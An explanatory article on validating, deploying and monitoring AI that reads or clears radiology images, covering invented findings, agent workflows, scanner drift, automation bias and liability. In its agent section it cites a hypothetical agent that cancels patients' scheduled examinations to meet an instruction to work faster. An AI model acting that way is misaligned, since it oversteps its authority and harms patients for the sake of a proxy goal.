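Hong estimates from several peer-reviewed studies that 15% to 20% of generated reports contain an invented or unsupported statement. She counts a statement as invented if it mentions something that was not in the model's input, such as an earlier scan that never took place. Under this definition, a real nodule placed in the wrong lung might count as an ordinary error, so a supplier's "hallucination rate" means little unless the supplier defines hallucination.

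A hospital can test whether the software invents findings or comparisons by removing or altering the input. It could ask for a report on a blank image, an X-ray of a knee, or a chest film flipped left to right. The software should refuse the first two and flag the third. If it writes a fluent chest report for a blank image, the text comes from what reports usually contain. The hospital could also remove the earlier film and check whether the report still contains the word "unchanged", which would be an invented comparison. The FDA is considering a similar requirement, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which lists refusing when appropriate among the abilities that makers might have to demonstrate.

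Drafts do seem to save time, though less than the Harrison.ai pilot suggests. RSNA describes a prospective trial of nearly 12,000 chest X-rays and 22 radiologists, in which reading time fell from about 189 to 160 seconds per film, a saving of 15%, or 48 minutes per 100 films. Carey adds that the quality of the final reports did not differ significantly.

The saving depends on how many drafts need correcting, because Hong finds that revising a report can take as much effort as writing one. In another study she cites, chest radiologists accepted 64% of more than 1,500 drafts unchanged. At that rate, the gain disappears if correcting a poor draft adds more than about 1.8 times the effort that a good draft saves.

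### Why a report is harder to test than a normal-or-not decision

A report can contain dozens of statements, and the more findings a model checks for, the more likely it is to report a false one. Suppose a model checks for 100 findings and has a specificity of 99% for each, meaning it is right 99% of the time when the finding is absent. If its errors are independent, its chance of reporting a normal film correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so nearly two in three healthy patients would get at least one false finding. To keep that share to 5%, the model would need a specificity of about 99.95% for each finding. If a system issued full reports alone, no radiologist would be there to catch these errors.

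Under the 3/n rule, a 1% limit on misses takes 300 cases, and a system that writes the whole report would need 300 cases of each finding. For a finding that appears on one film in 10,000, an ordinary series would need three million films. Collecting enough cases of every finding from many hospitals is also unrealistic. Cognita's chief executive, Louis Blankemeier, told Palmer that testing each finding "would be infeasible".

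If the maker cannot test the software on every finding, the hospital needs to know which ones it left out. A reasonable minimum would be separate results for possible cancers and for every finding that could kill or seriously harm a patient within days. For the remaining findings, experts could grade the errors in a large random sample of reports. The software should not report a finding as absent if it was tested on too few cases of that finding.

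The FDA has not decided what proof it will ask for. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no requirements and invites comments until 19 October. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency is considering an approach modelled on how doctors train and qualify. A product would first take standard tests of knowledge, analysis and safe behaviour. It would then be tested on real cases, perhaps in a silent trial or with clinicians judging its answers. The FDA has not settled how many cases these tests would need, which matters most for rare findings.

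The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises device makers, has found the agency reluctant to do this in the past. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

Until then, the radiologist's signature is the main protection, and it works only if the radiologist notices the errors. Aidoc acknowledges the risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, according to Hall (2026). If 5% of drafts contained a serious error and radiologists corrected nine in ten of them, one signed report in 200 would still contain a serious error from the software. A hospital can measure how many errors its radiologists catch by planting known ones in some drafts during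 a supervised test. It also needs to know how often the same radiologists make serious errors without drafts to tell whether the drafts make patients safer.

### What an agent adds

An agent chooses each step based on the result of the previous one. Bluethgen and colleagues describe how this could work for a chest X-ray. When the radiologist opens the examination, the agent receives an alert and retrieves the patient's earlier films from the image archive. It sends the old and new films to a chest X-ray model, puts the model's findings into a report template and files the draft for the radiologist to review. A more advanced agent could also check the draft against the images and book a follow-up scan.

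Giving a language model such tools can greatly improve its accuracy. Bluethgen and colleagues cite a study in which it rose from 30% to 87%. Two of them have a financial interest in Cognita, one as a co-founder, but they are frank about the risks. In 2025 they wrote that agentic AI had not yet entered radiology practice. Agents are already used elsewhere in health care. AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR*, a report from a Royal College of Radiologists conference, describes a Portuguese system that has triaged more than 40,000 callers to the national health line, with nurses reviewing its decisions.

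Errors can grow as they pass from one step to the next. In one of Bluethgen and colleagues' examples, a radiologist reports a 12 mm "part-solid ground-glass nodule", which calls for a CT scan in three to six months. One agent shortens this to a "ground-glass nodule", which calls for a scan in six to twelve months. A second agent changes it to a "pulmonary opacity", which has no clear follow-up recommendation. After these seemingly minor changes, the patient could miss a follow-up scan for a possible cancer.

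Small error rates also add up. If an agent takes six steps, gets each one right 98% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes the whole task correctly only 89% of the time (0.98^6). Testing each part separately would not reveal this or show how well the parts work together. Bluethgen and colleagues cite research in which improving the individual parts of a multi-agent system made the whole system perform worse.

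An agent may also behave differently when it repeats the same task, so one successful run proves little. Some researchers report the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, and others report the chance that all of them do. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the first figure over five attempts is 99.999% and the second is 59%. Each patient gets only one attempt, so a hospital should ask for the success rate on a single attempt, which is 90% here, and the share of cases in which repeated runs disagree.

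Researchers can sometimes prove mathematically that an image classifier's result will stay the same across a defined range of changes in brightness, contrast or noise. Panagiotis Kouvaros of the company Safe Intelligence told the Royal College's conference that this method does not work for agents, because nobody can set limits in advance on everything an agent might retrieve. His laboratory instead uses clinical protocols and decision rules to construct cases where an agent is likely to fail. These tests can find faults but, unlike a proof, can also miss them.

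### The proof each action needs

A hospital can let an agent do some steps alone and keep a person in charge of the others, so each step needs its own evidence.

| Action | A failure to test for | Proof needed before nobody checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch earlier images | It opens another patient's scan, or overlooks one | Thousands of correct matches, including patients with similar names, and a stop when it is unsure |
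| Call a detection tool | The tool crashes and the agent records "no nodules" | The tool's own accuracy on local images, and tests with deliberately broken tools |
| Draft the report | It invents, omits or misplaces a finding | Error rates by severity for each dangerous finding, against a strong reference standard |
| Check the draft | It repeats the mistake it made when drafting | The share of planted errors it catches |
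| Arrange follow-up | It orders a needless scan, chooses the wrong interval or cancels an appointment | A prospective study of its orders and of what happened to the patients, with firm limits on what it can order |

Bluethgen and colleagues list both the crashed tool and the cancelled appointment as possible failures. In the second, the agent cancels scheduled examinations to save time, which would satisfy a badly worded instruction to work faster.

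Fetching images is the safest step to hand over to an agent first, because a computer can check the patient's identity against the record and a radiologist can see which images the agent used. Checking the draft report calls for more caution, because a model that overlooks a nodule when writing the draft may overlook it again when checking. A separately developed detection tool would make a better checker.

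Software that arranges follow-up needs the strongest proof because it changes what happens to the patient. The FDA's discussion paper ranks software by how independently it acts, from giving information to acting without supervision. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists starting a set of clinical orders as an example of fully autonomous action. An agent that ordered CT scans would be in the top category even if a radiologist had signed the X-ray report. In the UK, it would also be subject to radiation rules that require an identified referrer and practitioner for every exposure.

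In June 2026 the FDA cleared a language model product from UpDoc that can adjust a diabetic patient's insulin within limits a physician has approved, according to MedTech Dive. An imaging agent could be given similarly limited authority, for instance to book a follow-up scan only when a radiologist has confirmed the nodule and the guideline gives a single interval.

### The RSNA debate on autonomous reading

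At RSNA's 2025 meeting, Saurabh Jha argued that software should report chest X-rays on its own, and Gefter argued against this. Jha's best argument concerns portable X-rays of hospital inpatients. He said doctors use these films as a data point, much like a white blood cell count, and pathologists don't recheck every automated count. He would limit the report to where the tubes and lines are, whether the lungs hold more or less air than before, and whether there is a pneumothorax.

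This proposal avoids much of the difficulty of testing a full report, because researchers can count the answers to three fixed questions. But a blood analyser measures a known quantity, while a chest film can show a disease that nobody was looking for. A report limited to three items would leave out an unexpected lung mass unless someone else looked at the film. Even the question about tubes is hard, because, as members of the audience pointed out, software would have to recognise an enormous range of devices, their correct positions and the ways they can break. Jha's case is also much weaker for an outpatient with a cough, whose X-ray may show the first sign of cancer.

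Gefter replied that current models invent findings and are not accurate or comprehensive enough to read every film. He added that autonomous reading would need continuous, real-time detection of drift, which he said does not exist. He wants radiologists and software to work together because they make different kinds of mistakes and can correct each other.

According to Klenske, Jha answers that some studies found radiologists performed worse with AI. Those findings show that working together does not automatically improve accuracy, but not that the software would do better alone. His objection to having a radiologist check every film is correct about workload but does not address safety.

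The two men in the debate partly agree. Gefter accepts autonomous software for narrow tasks, such as identifying normal films or screening for tuberculosis where radiologists are scarce. He would also let software handle findings it can make with certainty and pass the rest to a radiologist. Jha wants radiologists to oversee quality. They differ mainly on whether reading a chest X-ray is a narrow task, which depends on why the doctor ordered the X-ray.

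The organisers asked Hong to judge, but she did not choose a winner. She set three conditions for autonomy: no invented findings, consistent performance across all findings, and a clear legal and regulatory framework. She expects developers to solve the problem of invented findings "very soon", partly by making models write in a fixed structure and by checking each report afterwards.

No test can confirm that a model meets her first condition. If a model invents nothing in 3,000 reports, its true rate of invention could still be as high as one in 1,000. Human reports contain errors too, so a limit on harmful inventions, set before the test, would be more useful. The second condition matters more for patients, because a model could avoid every invention by reporting only the most obvious findings and missing the faint ones.

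In an informal RSNA poll, 68.4% of respondents sided with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha. The audience estimated that wide-ranging autonomous reading was about 20 years away. Neither figure is a good basis for planning, since both come from people whose work is at stake and AI has improved quickly since the debate. A hospital would do better to ask which films it wants the software to report and whether the maker has tested it on those.

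## Setting up and supervising a running system

Once a hospital has chosen which examinations the software may clear, it must adjust the software to its own machines and patients, then monitor it for declining performance. Automated counts can show within days that the software is clearing many more images than before. A rise in missed disease takes much longer to detect, because someone must either re-read cleared images or wait for patients to fall ill.

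### Setting a threshold for each machine

Setting up a system begins with choosing its threshold, and the maker's default is only a starting point. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran iCAD's ProFound AI on 22,673 Swiss screening mammograms from three types of machine. The software scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. The researchers looked for the threshold that best separated women with cancer from women without it, first for all the machines together and then for each one.

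| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Median score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Cancers found at screening | 62 | 20 | 33 |
| Of these, missed by the software with one threshold for all machines | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Missed with a separate threshold for each machine | 4 | 2 | 8 |

With a single threshold, the software missed more than a third of the cancers on the Philips machine. With a separate threshold, it still missed nearly a quarter, and Blum and colleagues suggest that some machines may be unsuitable for AI altogether. The training data may be the cause, since an iCAD executive told them most of the images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

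The study simulated software that decides alone whom to recall. Rule-out software would use a lower threshold and miss fewer cancers, but it would have the same problem. About a quarter of the cancers imaged on the Philips machine scored 16 or less, while three-quarters of those imaged on the Siemens machine scored 56 or more, so a single low threshold could still miss a larger share of the Philips cancers. Only 33 cancers came from the Philips machine, so the exact shares are uncertain.

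A hospital should use past images from each machine to find the threshold that meets its target sensitivity, then confirm the result in a silent trial. The trial also shows what share of each machine's examinations the software would clear in an ordinary week, which is the baseline for later monitoring. If a machine's past images include too few known cancers to set a threshold, radiologists should continue to read all its images.

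### Listing what the software may never clear

The next step is to write a list of examinations that always go to a human. Software makers have their own lists. Google's mammography software excludes women with implants, non-standard views and images smaller than 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

The hospital's list should be longer. For chest X-rays, it could include children, films taken at the bedside, patients with known cancer and anyone who has recently had chest surgery. Nash and colleagues point out that a reader has to tell expected changes after an operation from those that need urgent treatment. Some referrals belong on the list whatever the film shows, such as one for a smoker who is losing weight. For mammograms, it could include women who report a lump or have had breast cancer,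 and every image from a machine that the hospital has not yet tested with the software.

The hospital's computer system should apply the list before an image reaches the software, and send the examination to a radiologist if the relevant information is missing. Examinations the software cannot process should also go to a radiologist, and these can add up to a lot of work. In the Swiss study, one site's machine was incompatible with the software until September 2023, which ruled out 4,256 examinations, and another 485 failed because of other technical problems or incomplete images.

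Image quality needs a separate check because no radiologist sees the mammograms that the AI clears, and so none can ask for a blurred or badly positioned one to be repeated. The researchers who ran the Córdoba trial want automated image-quality control in place before any programme leaves examinations unread, Radiology Business reports.

### Starting with a small share

A public clinic in Singapore has tried an arrangement that could serve as a stage between a silent trial and having no radiologist read some films. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes how it has worked since January 2025. The clinic's doctors used to wait about an hour for a radiologist's report, or two to three hours on busy days. Now, if Lunit's chest X-ray software classifies a film as normal, the doctor can look at the film and send the patient home at once.

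A radiologist still reports every film, on the same day if the software marks it abnormal and by the following day if the software marks it normal. A doctor who doubts a "normal" result can ask for an early report. Once the radiologist has reported the film, a doctor checks the report, and the clinic can call the patient back.

The clinic lowered the software's threshold from the default of 0.15 to 0.10 after testing it locally. At the new setting, the software had a sensitivity of 93.2%, a specificity of 71.7% and a negative predictive value of 91.3%. About one in 11 of the films it called normal was therefore abnormal, which would be far too many if nobody else read them.

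The software called a smaller share of films normal in live use than in the test. The published figures imply that about half of the test films were abnormal and that the software called about 39% of all test films normal. Over ten weeks in the clinic, it called 177 of 587 films normal, or 30%. A general clinic is unlikely to have a higher share of abnormal films than the test set, so the software probably flagged a larger share of normal films than it had in the test. A hospital counting on the test figure would have overestimated how many patients could leave early.

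Kuang and colleagues interviewed 20 of the doctors but did not count missed findings or patients called back, so their study does not show whether the arrangement is safe. Doctors liked being able to send patients home sooner, and they trusted the software largely because a radiologist would check the film afterwards. Some saw little benefit, including one who sees about 40 patients a day and orders chest X-rays for perhaps two of them.

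The arrangement saves radiologists no work, but it is useful as a trial stage because a radiologist finds each miss within a day, while the clinic can still call the patient back. After a few months, a hospital could let the software clear the lowest-scoring tenth of films from one group of patients, and increase the share only if re-reading shows few misses. Breast screening would need a different first stage, because no doctor sees the woman and her mammogram together before she gets her result.

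### Deciding in advance when to stop

Before a hospital lets AI read films without a radiologist, it should write down what would make it stop, because stopping will be harder once the hospital depends on the time saved.

The quickest warning is a change in the share of examinations that the software clears. Suppose it normally clears 60% of the 100 films that a machine produces each day. With only chance variation, the daily figure will fall between about 50% and 70% on 95% of days. Over a week of 500 films, the range narrows to about 56% to 64%. A daily limit would therefore catch only a large shift, while a weekly limit could be tight enough to catch smaller ones. The hospital could pause clearing for any machine that goes outside its weekly limit, or that has had a repair or a software update, until someone has checked the scores again.

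One named radiologist, with a deputy for every working day, should be able to stop the software without asking the supplier or the hospital's managers, since both have reasons to keep it running. Restarting it should require a second person's agreement. For every examination the software clears, the hospital should record the imaging machine, the score, the threshold and the software version. If the radiologist stops it, the hospital can use these records to find the images the software may have misread and have radiologists read them.

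A hospital also needs enough readers to take over if it stops using the software. If the software clears 100,000 chest X-rays a year, stopping it adds about 1,900 a week to radiologists' lists. A hospital that has cut those reading hours may be reluctant to stop the software, so it should arrange reserve capacity beforehand, perhaps with an outside reading service.

Nash and colleagues would also let the referring clinician ask a radiologist to read any film the AI has cleared. Clinicians can use this option only if they know that no radiologist has seen the film, so Nash and colleagues want such reports labelled as AI-generated. The option mainly protects patients whose doctor has a reason to doubt a "normal" report. In breast screening, only the woman herself could make the request.

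### What the hospital loses when nobody reads the cleared images

Radiology departments check their work with discrepancy audits, in which they compare two readings of the same image and investigate the differences. Double reading continually produces such comparisons because each disagreement between the two readers is recorded. A silent trial does too, because radiologists read every film that the software scores. Nash and colleagues point out that these comparisons are no longer available when radiologists stop reporting the films.

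They do not expect incident reports to replace it, because staff report few problems with medical devices. They suggest that radiologists report a random selection of cleared films, but how much this reveals depends on the sample size.

Suppose software clears 100,000 chest X-rays a year and misses something clinically significant in one of every 1,000, or 100 a year. If radiologists re-read a random 5% of the cleared films, or 5,000, they can expect to find five of those misses, or ten if the miss rate doubles.

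The actual number of misses found will vary by chance. If the expected number is λ, the probability of finding exactly k misses is e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k! (the Poisson distribution). The probability of finding ten or more is about 3% when λ is five and 54% when λ is ten. An alarm set at ten misses would therefore go off falsely in about 3% of ordinary years. It would fail to go off in nearly half of the years in which the software missed 200 significant findings instead of 100.

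Re-reading more films helps:

| Share of cleared films re-read | Misses expected at the usual rate | Alarm set at | False alarm in an ordinary year | Chance of catching a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 10 | 3% | 54% |
| 10% | 10 | 17 | 3% | 78% |
| 20% | 20 | 30 | 2% | 96% |

A hospital that cannot spare the time for a larger sample could add an earlier warning. With a 5% sample of films, a warning at eight misses would catch a doubled miss rate 78% of the time, but would also go off in 13% of ordinary years. That is too often to stop the software each time, so the hospital could re-read another 5,000 films instead.

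These figures assume that the second reader finds every miss. If radiologists notice only 80% of them, the expected numbers fall to four and eight, and the alarm at ten detects a doubled rate only 28% of the time. The hospital should mix the cleared films into ordinary reading lists, so that radiologists read them with their usual care, without knowing that the software has classified them as normal.

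The two largest British tests also found miss rates higher than one in 1,000. The rate in the NHS silent trial was one in 400, at which 5,000 re-reads would find 12 or 13 misses in an ordinary year. The hospital would have more misses to deal with, but a doubling of the rate would be easier to detect.

The hospital could draw a second sample from films that scored just below the threshold, where misses are probably more common. Radiologists would find more misses per hour of reading, but the hospital could not use this sample to estimate the overall miss rate. For the same reason, it needs to count separately any misses found because a clinician asked for a reading.

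### Why breast screening needs a cancer registry

Random re-reading works much less well for mammograms, because cancers are rare. In the earlier example of 100,000 screened women, the software cleared 60,000 and missed 19 detectable cancers among them, or about 0.3 per 1,000. If radiologists re-read 5% of the cleared examinations, or 3,000, they would find about one cancer. If the miss rate doubled, they would find about two, a difference too small for any alarm to detect reliably.

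Radiologists would have to re-read nearly 16,000 examinations, more than a quarter of those the software cleared, to expect to find five cancers. They would also recall some healthy women. In the German PRAIM study, radiologists recalled 1.2% of the women whose examinations the software had tagged as normal. At that rate, 16,000 re-reads would lead to about 190 recalls.

A breast screening programme has to match its list of cleared women against a cancer registry, which records cancers wherever doctors diagnose them. The Swiss programme that Blum and colleagues studied can do this because each woman has a unique screening identifier. For the 22,673 mammograms from 2022 and 2023, the match identified 15 cancers diagnosed within a year of screening.

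In England, where women return for screening every three years, a programme that starts using AI to clear mammograms in January 2027 could not finish counting missed cancers among the first women until 2030. By then it would probably be using different software. Vara, for example, replaced its AI models three times during the 20 months of the PRAIM study.

A serious problem can go unnoticed even when every interval cancer is counted. At the rates English researchers have measured, 100,000 screened women would develop about 290 interval cancers over three years, and chance alone moves that figure up or down by about 17. If the software's misses doubled from 19 to 38, the total would rise by at most 19, which would be hard to tell from chance. The programme needs to count cancers separately among the women the software cleared, and radiologists need to review those women's mammograms to see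 which cancers were already visible.

### When a software update changed the scores

Drift is a change in the software's performance after approval. In a well-documented case from the north-east of Scotland, researchers ran a product called Mia on the mammograms of 55,916 women screened between 2016 and 2019. At its preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled.

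After the maker worked out a local threshold, the researchers noticed sudden jumps in Mia's recall rate. The service had five mammography machines of the same model, and the jumps came at different times on four of them. The image files showed that the cause was an upgrade to the machines' software, from version 1.7 to 1.8, and that Mia itself had not changed.

| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
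|---|---|---|
| Share of women Mia would have recalled each month | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| Share the first human reader recalled each month | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

The human readers performed much as before, so their results did not show that the images had become harder for Mia to score correctly. Because the machines were upgraded at different times, the average score across all of them would have risen gradually, hiding the cause. A hospital should therefore plot the scores for each machine separately and require its equipment supplier to announce every upgrade.

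The researchers fixed this by setting one threshold for images taken before the upgrade (0.27 on a scale of 0 to 1) and another for images taken after it (0.43). With both thresholds, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of women. It flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening, compared with 261 for the first human reader. There were too few cancers after the upgrade to set the second threshold reliably, so the researchers had to supply another 35. A service that clears examinations would face the same problem after each upgrade, and would have to return that machine's images to radiologists until it had collected enough cancers to set a new threshold.

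In Scotland, the scores rose, so rule-out software would have cleared fewer examinations and the radiologists would soon have noticed the extra work. An upgrade that lowered the scores would be more dangerous, because the software would clear more examinations, including more with cancer, and the radiologists would notice only that they had less to read. Software can also score examinations too low, as it did on the Swiss Philips machine.

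The more recent London silent trial of Google's software shows how hard it is to correct a threshold quickly. The researchers reviewed the software's performance after two weeks, when they did not yet know which women would develop cancer, so they had to judge it by its recall rate. They wanted that rate to be at most two percentage points above the first human reader's. After they changed the threshold, the software recalled 6.7% of women at one service and 10% at the other. The human readers recalled 4.7% at both, so the software was still well outside the target at the second service.

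Both rates varied widely from week to week, so drift was hard to distinguish from chance. In about two months, the two services found only 73 cancers among 9,266 women, too few to check whether the software worked equally well for different groups of women. The researchers call for independent systems that monitor such software in real time.

### What Vara's monitoring system can detect

Vara's ATMON is a monitoring system of this kind, but Vara both runs it and sells the software it monitors. According to Vara, ATMON tracks a site's operating point, changes in mammography equipment, the health of the system, daily performance signals, the recall rate and the cancer detection rate to determine when the site should return to full human reading. The company says it has tracked every case since clinical use began in Germany in 2019.

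None of the signals can show that a particular cleared woman has cancer. They differ in how well they could reveal that the software has begun to miss more cancers overall:

| Signal | What it could reveal | Could it reveal a rise in missed cancers? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating point | A threshold that no longer suits the site | Indirectly, if scores have shifted a lot |
| Equipment changes | A new or upgraded machine | No, but it can prompt a check before any harm |
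| System health | Images that fail to reach the software | No |
| Daily performance signals | Perhaps a jump in the share of examinations cleared | Indirectly, if the jump is large |
| Recall rate | Changes in how many women have further tests | Hardly, since recalls can fall for harmless reasons |
| Cancer detection rate | A fall in the number of cancers found | Only if the rise is very large |

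The cancer detection rate is not sensitive enough to show that the software is missing more cancers, although it looks like the most direct of these measures. In the example of 100,000 women, radiologists find 611 cancers and the software clears 19. If the software cleared twice as many, radiologists would find 592. Chance alone moves the yearly figure by about 25 in either direction, so the programme would not notice the drop. At a site that screens 10,000 women a year, the count would fall from 61 to 59.

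ATMON should still catch a sudden shift that affects many images, such as the one in Scotland. It would probably not catch software that had started to overlook one uncommon type of tumour, because neither the scores nor the share of cleared examinations would change much. To find that fault, radiologists would have to re-read cleared examinations, or the examinations would have to be matched with a cancer registry. Vara mentions neither in its account of ATMON.

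The seven years of monitoring also took place while radiologists were reading every examination, so Vara could compare the software's "normal" tags with their findings. A programme cannot make that comparison for examinations that no radiologist reads.

In its account, Vara mentions no outside test of ATMON. The notified body presumably examined the system before certifying the product, but its assessment is not public. Vara also does not say what limits trigger a return to full reading, how often this has happened, or how many of those occasions were false alarms. A programme should ask for all of these. It could also test ATMON during a silent trial by feeding in images with altered contrast or from an unfamiliar machine and timing how long it takes to react.

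Press coverage has overstated what such a monitoring system can do. In *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review*, Ofonagoro (2026) writes that Vara built it "to ensure that the AI always returns an accurate reading". The signals Vara lists can show that the software's behavior has changed, but the software could miss cancers without any such change.

### Would it be safer for a human to check every result?

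One alternative is to have a radiologist confirm each "normal" result before it goes out. This would satisfy most laws and guidelines, but how much safer it is depends on whether radiologists still examine the images carefully once they know the software's answer.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested for automation bias with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, and saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

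| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. Part of the gap exists because correct suggestions help, so the table overstates the harm from wrong ones. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) adds that the AI was simulated and that the figures do not transfer directly to practice. Nearly a third of the suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Rarer errors might do less harm overall, but a radiologist who has seen the software be right hundreds of times in a row has even less reason to doubt it.

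AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a newer experiment with a real product. A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. On the cancers the software failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they fixed their gaze slightly less often and for less time when reading these cases with AI.

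The readers were better at dismissing false alarms. Their specificity rose from 21% to 39% on images of healthy women that the software had wrongly marked. So the human check was weakest for cancers that the software did not mark, which is the error that matters when it clears an examination. The experiment was small, with only 14 such cases, and its readers knew they were in a study.

If sensitivity fell in the same proportion in a screening programme, radiologists checking the 60,000 cleared examinations would find about ten of the 19 missed cancers, or one for every 6,000 readings. A biased check is still better than none, but a programme that has enough radiologists for those readings would do better to hide the software's result until the radiologist has recorded an opinion.

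For chest X-rays, human checking may not improve accuracy. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes a 2026 study from Munich in which five radiologists read the films of 1,200 patients five times, once unaided and once with each of four commercial products. None consistently made the radiologists more accurate. For fluid around the lung and nodules, several combinations of radiologist and product did worse because the radiologists reported more findings that were not there.

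Three of the five radiologists became faster by 6 to 17 seconds per case, or 10 to 28 minutes per 100 patients. The other two showed no significant time saving. Four of the five felt more confident, though they were no more accurate. The radiologists had between one and six years of experience, so senior readers might respond differently.

The joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), from five radiology societies, warns that automation bias can weaken human oversight of software, and also describes the opposite problem, in which readers reject what the software tells them. Because of automation bias, a signature from a radiologist who has glanced at a film labelled "normal" is weak evidence of oversight. The AI Act's duty of human oversight also expects supervisors to guard against trusting a system too much. A hospital that chooses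 human checking can test it with planted errors, as it would for draft reports.

A hospital may learn more about the software's miss rate from a few thousand careful readings by radiologists who do not know the software's answer than from 100,000 hurried confirmations. But the confirmations can help any patient whose disease they catch, while reading a 5% sample cannot help the other 95% of patients.

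### The work left for radiologists

Removing normal examinations also changes how radiologists read the rest. In the example of 100,000 women, the cancer rate is 6.3 per 1,000 across all examinations and 15.3 per 1,000 among those radiologists read. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, a 2024 reader study, warns that this higher rate may lead radiologists to change, without realising it, how suspicious an image must look before they flag it.

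The usual benchmarks stop working too, because they assume an average mix of women. Suppose a radiologist used to recall 4% of the women whose mammograms she read. Once the software has removed 60% of the examinations, nearly all of them normal, she might recall 8% or 9% of the remaining women even though her judgment hasn't changed. A programme that kept its old limits would wrongly judge her careless. It needs new benchmarks based on the mix of examinations that radiologists now read.

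Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists will be too suspicious of chest X-rays that the software did not clear. At cautious thresholds, the software leaves many normal films for radiologists to read, and a radiologist who assumes that each one must show something abnormal may report a harmless shadow and send a healthy patient for a CT scan. The hospital should tell its radiologists what share of the films on their lists is likely to be normal.

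Nash and colleagues also suggest more frequent breaks to reduce fatigue. They propose that trainees work through teaching lists of normal films or write a second report on films the software has cleared. Radiologists would also see normal films in the random audit sample, which they have to read anyway. Trainees' reports should not replace the audit, because inexperienced readers may miss the same faint findings as the software.

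These effects on radiologists are plausible, but Nash and colleagues present no measurements to support them. A hospital could measure them by having its radiologists read the same test set of normal and abnormal films before the software starts clearing examinations and again a year later.

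## Who answers for a missed finding

Suppose a European screening programme lets software clear mammograms without a radiologist. In January 2027 the software clears a 58-year-old woman's mammogram, and the programme sends her a normal result. Fourteen months later she finds a lump, and a biopsy shows an invasive cancer. No radiologist read her mammogram, so the programme cannot ask anyone what they saw, as it could if two radiologists had read it.

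### What the woman is told

Her result letter may not have mentioned software. Data protection law probably entitles her to know about a decision that a computer made alone. The AI Act adds little, because its duty to tell people that a high-risk system helps make decisions about them applies to a list of uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, that does not include medical devices.

When a woman is diagnosed with breast cancer after only software read her mammogram, the programme should tell her so, even if no error has come to light, because otherwise she has no reason to ask. England's legal duty of candour, for example, requires health services to tell patients about certain harmful incidents in their care. But someone first has to recognise an incident, and every screening programme has interval cancers that are nobody's fault.

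### Who investigates, and with what records

The investigation should start with whether the cancer was visible in January 2027. Radiologists who know where the tumour later appeared tend to see signs of it, so the reviewers should read her mammogram without knowing this, mixed in with those of healthy women. Swiss radiologists saw signs of only 31% of interval cancers even in hindsight, so many women in her position will learn that no reader could have found the cancer. Neither the programme nor the maker should choose the reviewers, since either may have to pay.

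If the cancer was visible, the investigators need the original image, the hospital's record of the software's score, and the machine's upgrade history to find out why the score was low. The AI Act will require hospitals to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months once its rules for medical devices apply. A hospital that kept them for only six months would have deleted the patient's logs eight months before her diagnosis. The Act also requires the retention period to suit the system's purpose, so hospitals would need to keep screening logs for years.

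Investigators can run the stored image through a fixed classifier again and should get the same score. This works only if the maker still has the version the programme used in January 2027. Because models change often, a programme's contract should require the maker to keep every version used to clear examinations.

Her case may never reach a regulator. European device law requires manufacturers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, but it defines an incident mainly as a malfunction or a decline in performance. A maker whose instructions give a sensitivity of 97% could argue that the software was working as described when it missed her cancer. Nash and colleagues want hospitals and national bodies to have procedures for spotting patterns in such errors. A programme could help by reporting every visible cancer that the software missed, whether or not the maker considers it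 an incident.

The US FDA publishes reports of device problems in its MAUDE database. Hospitals and manufacturers do not report every problem, and the database does not record how often each device is used, so nobody can calculate a miss rate from it.

### Why the usual disclaimer fails

According to Nash and colleagues, the instructions for radiology AI typically make the healthcare professional who uses it responsible for every resulting decision. This is reasonable if a radiologist looks at the image and can reject the software's suggestion. In the woman's case, no professional made the decision that harmed her. The radiographer took the image but did not interpret it, and the radiologist who had approved the threshold months earlier never saw the image.

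In April 2026, Nash and colleagues found no established framework for accountability when AI misses a finding. They report that some people would hold the manufacturer responsible and others the hospital, and they expect the courts to settle much of the question.

The manufacturer built the software and sold it as able to work without a radiologist. The manufacturer also knows more than anyone about which tumours the software misses, can correct a fault everywhere with one update, and can include the cost of insurance in the price. But it does not control how staff position the woman or maintain the machine, and it may not control the threshold. Any useful rule-out system will miss some cancers, so a manufacturer that had to pay for every missed cancer would be paying even when the software was not at fault.

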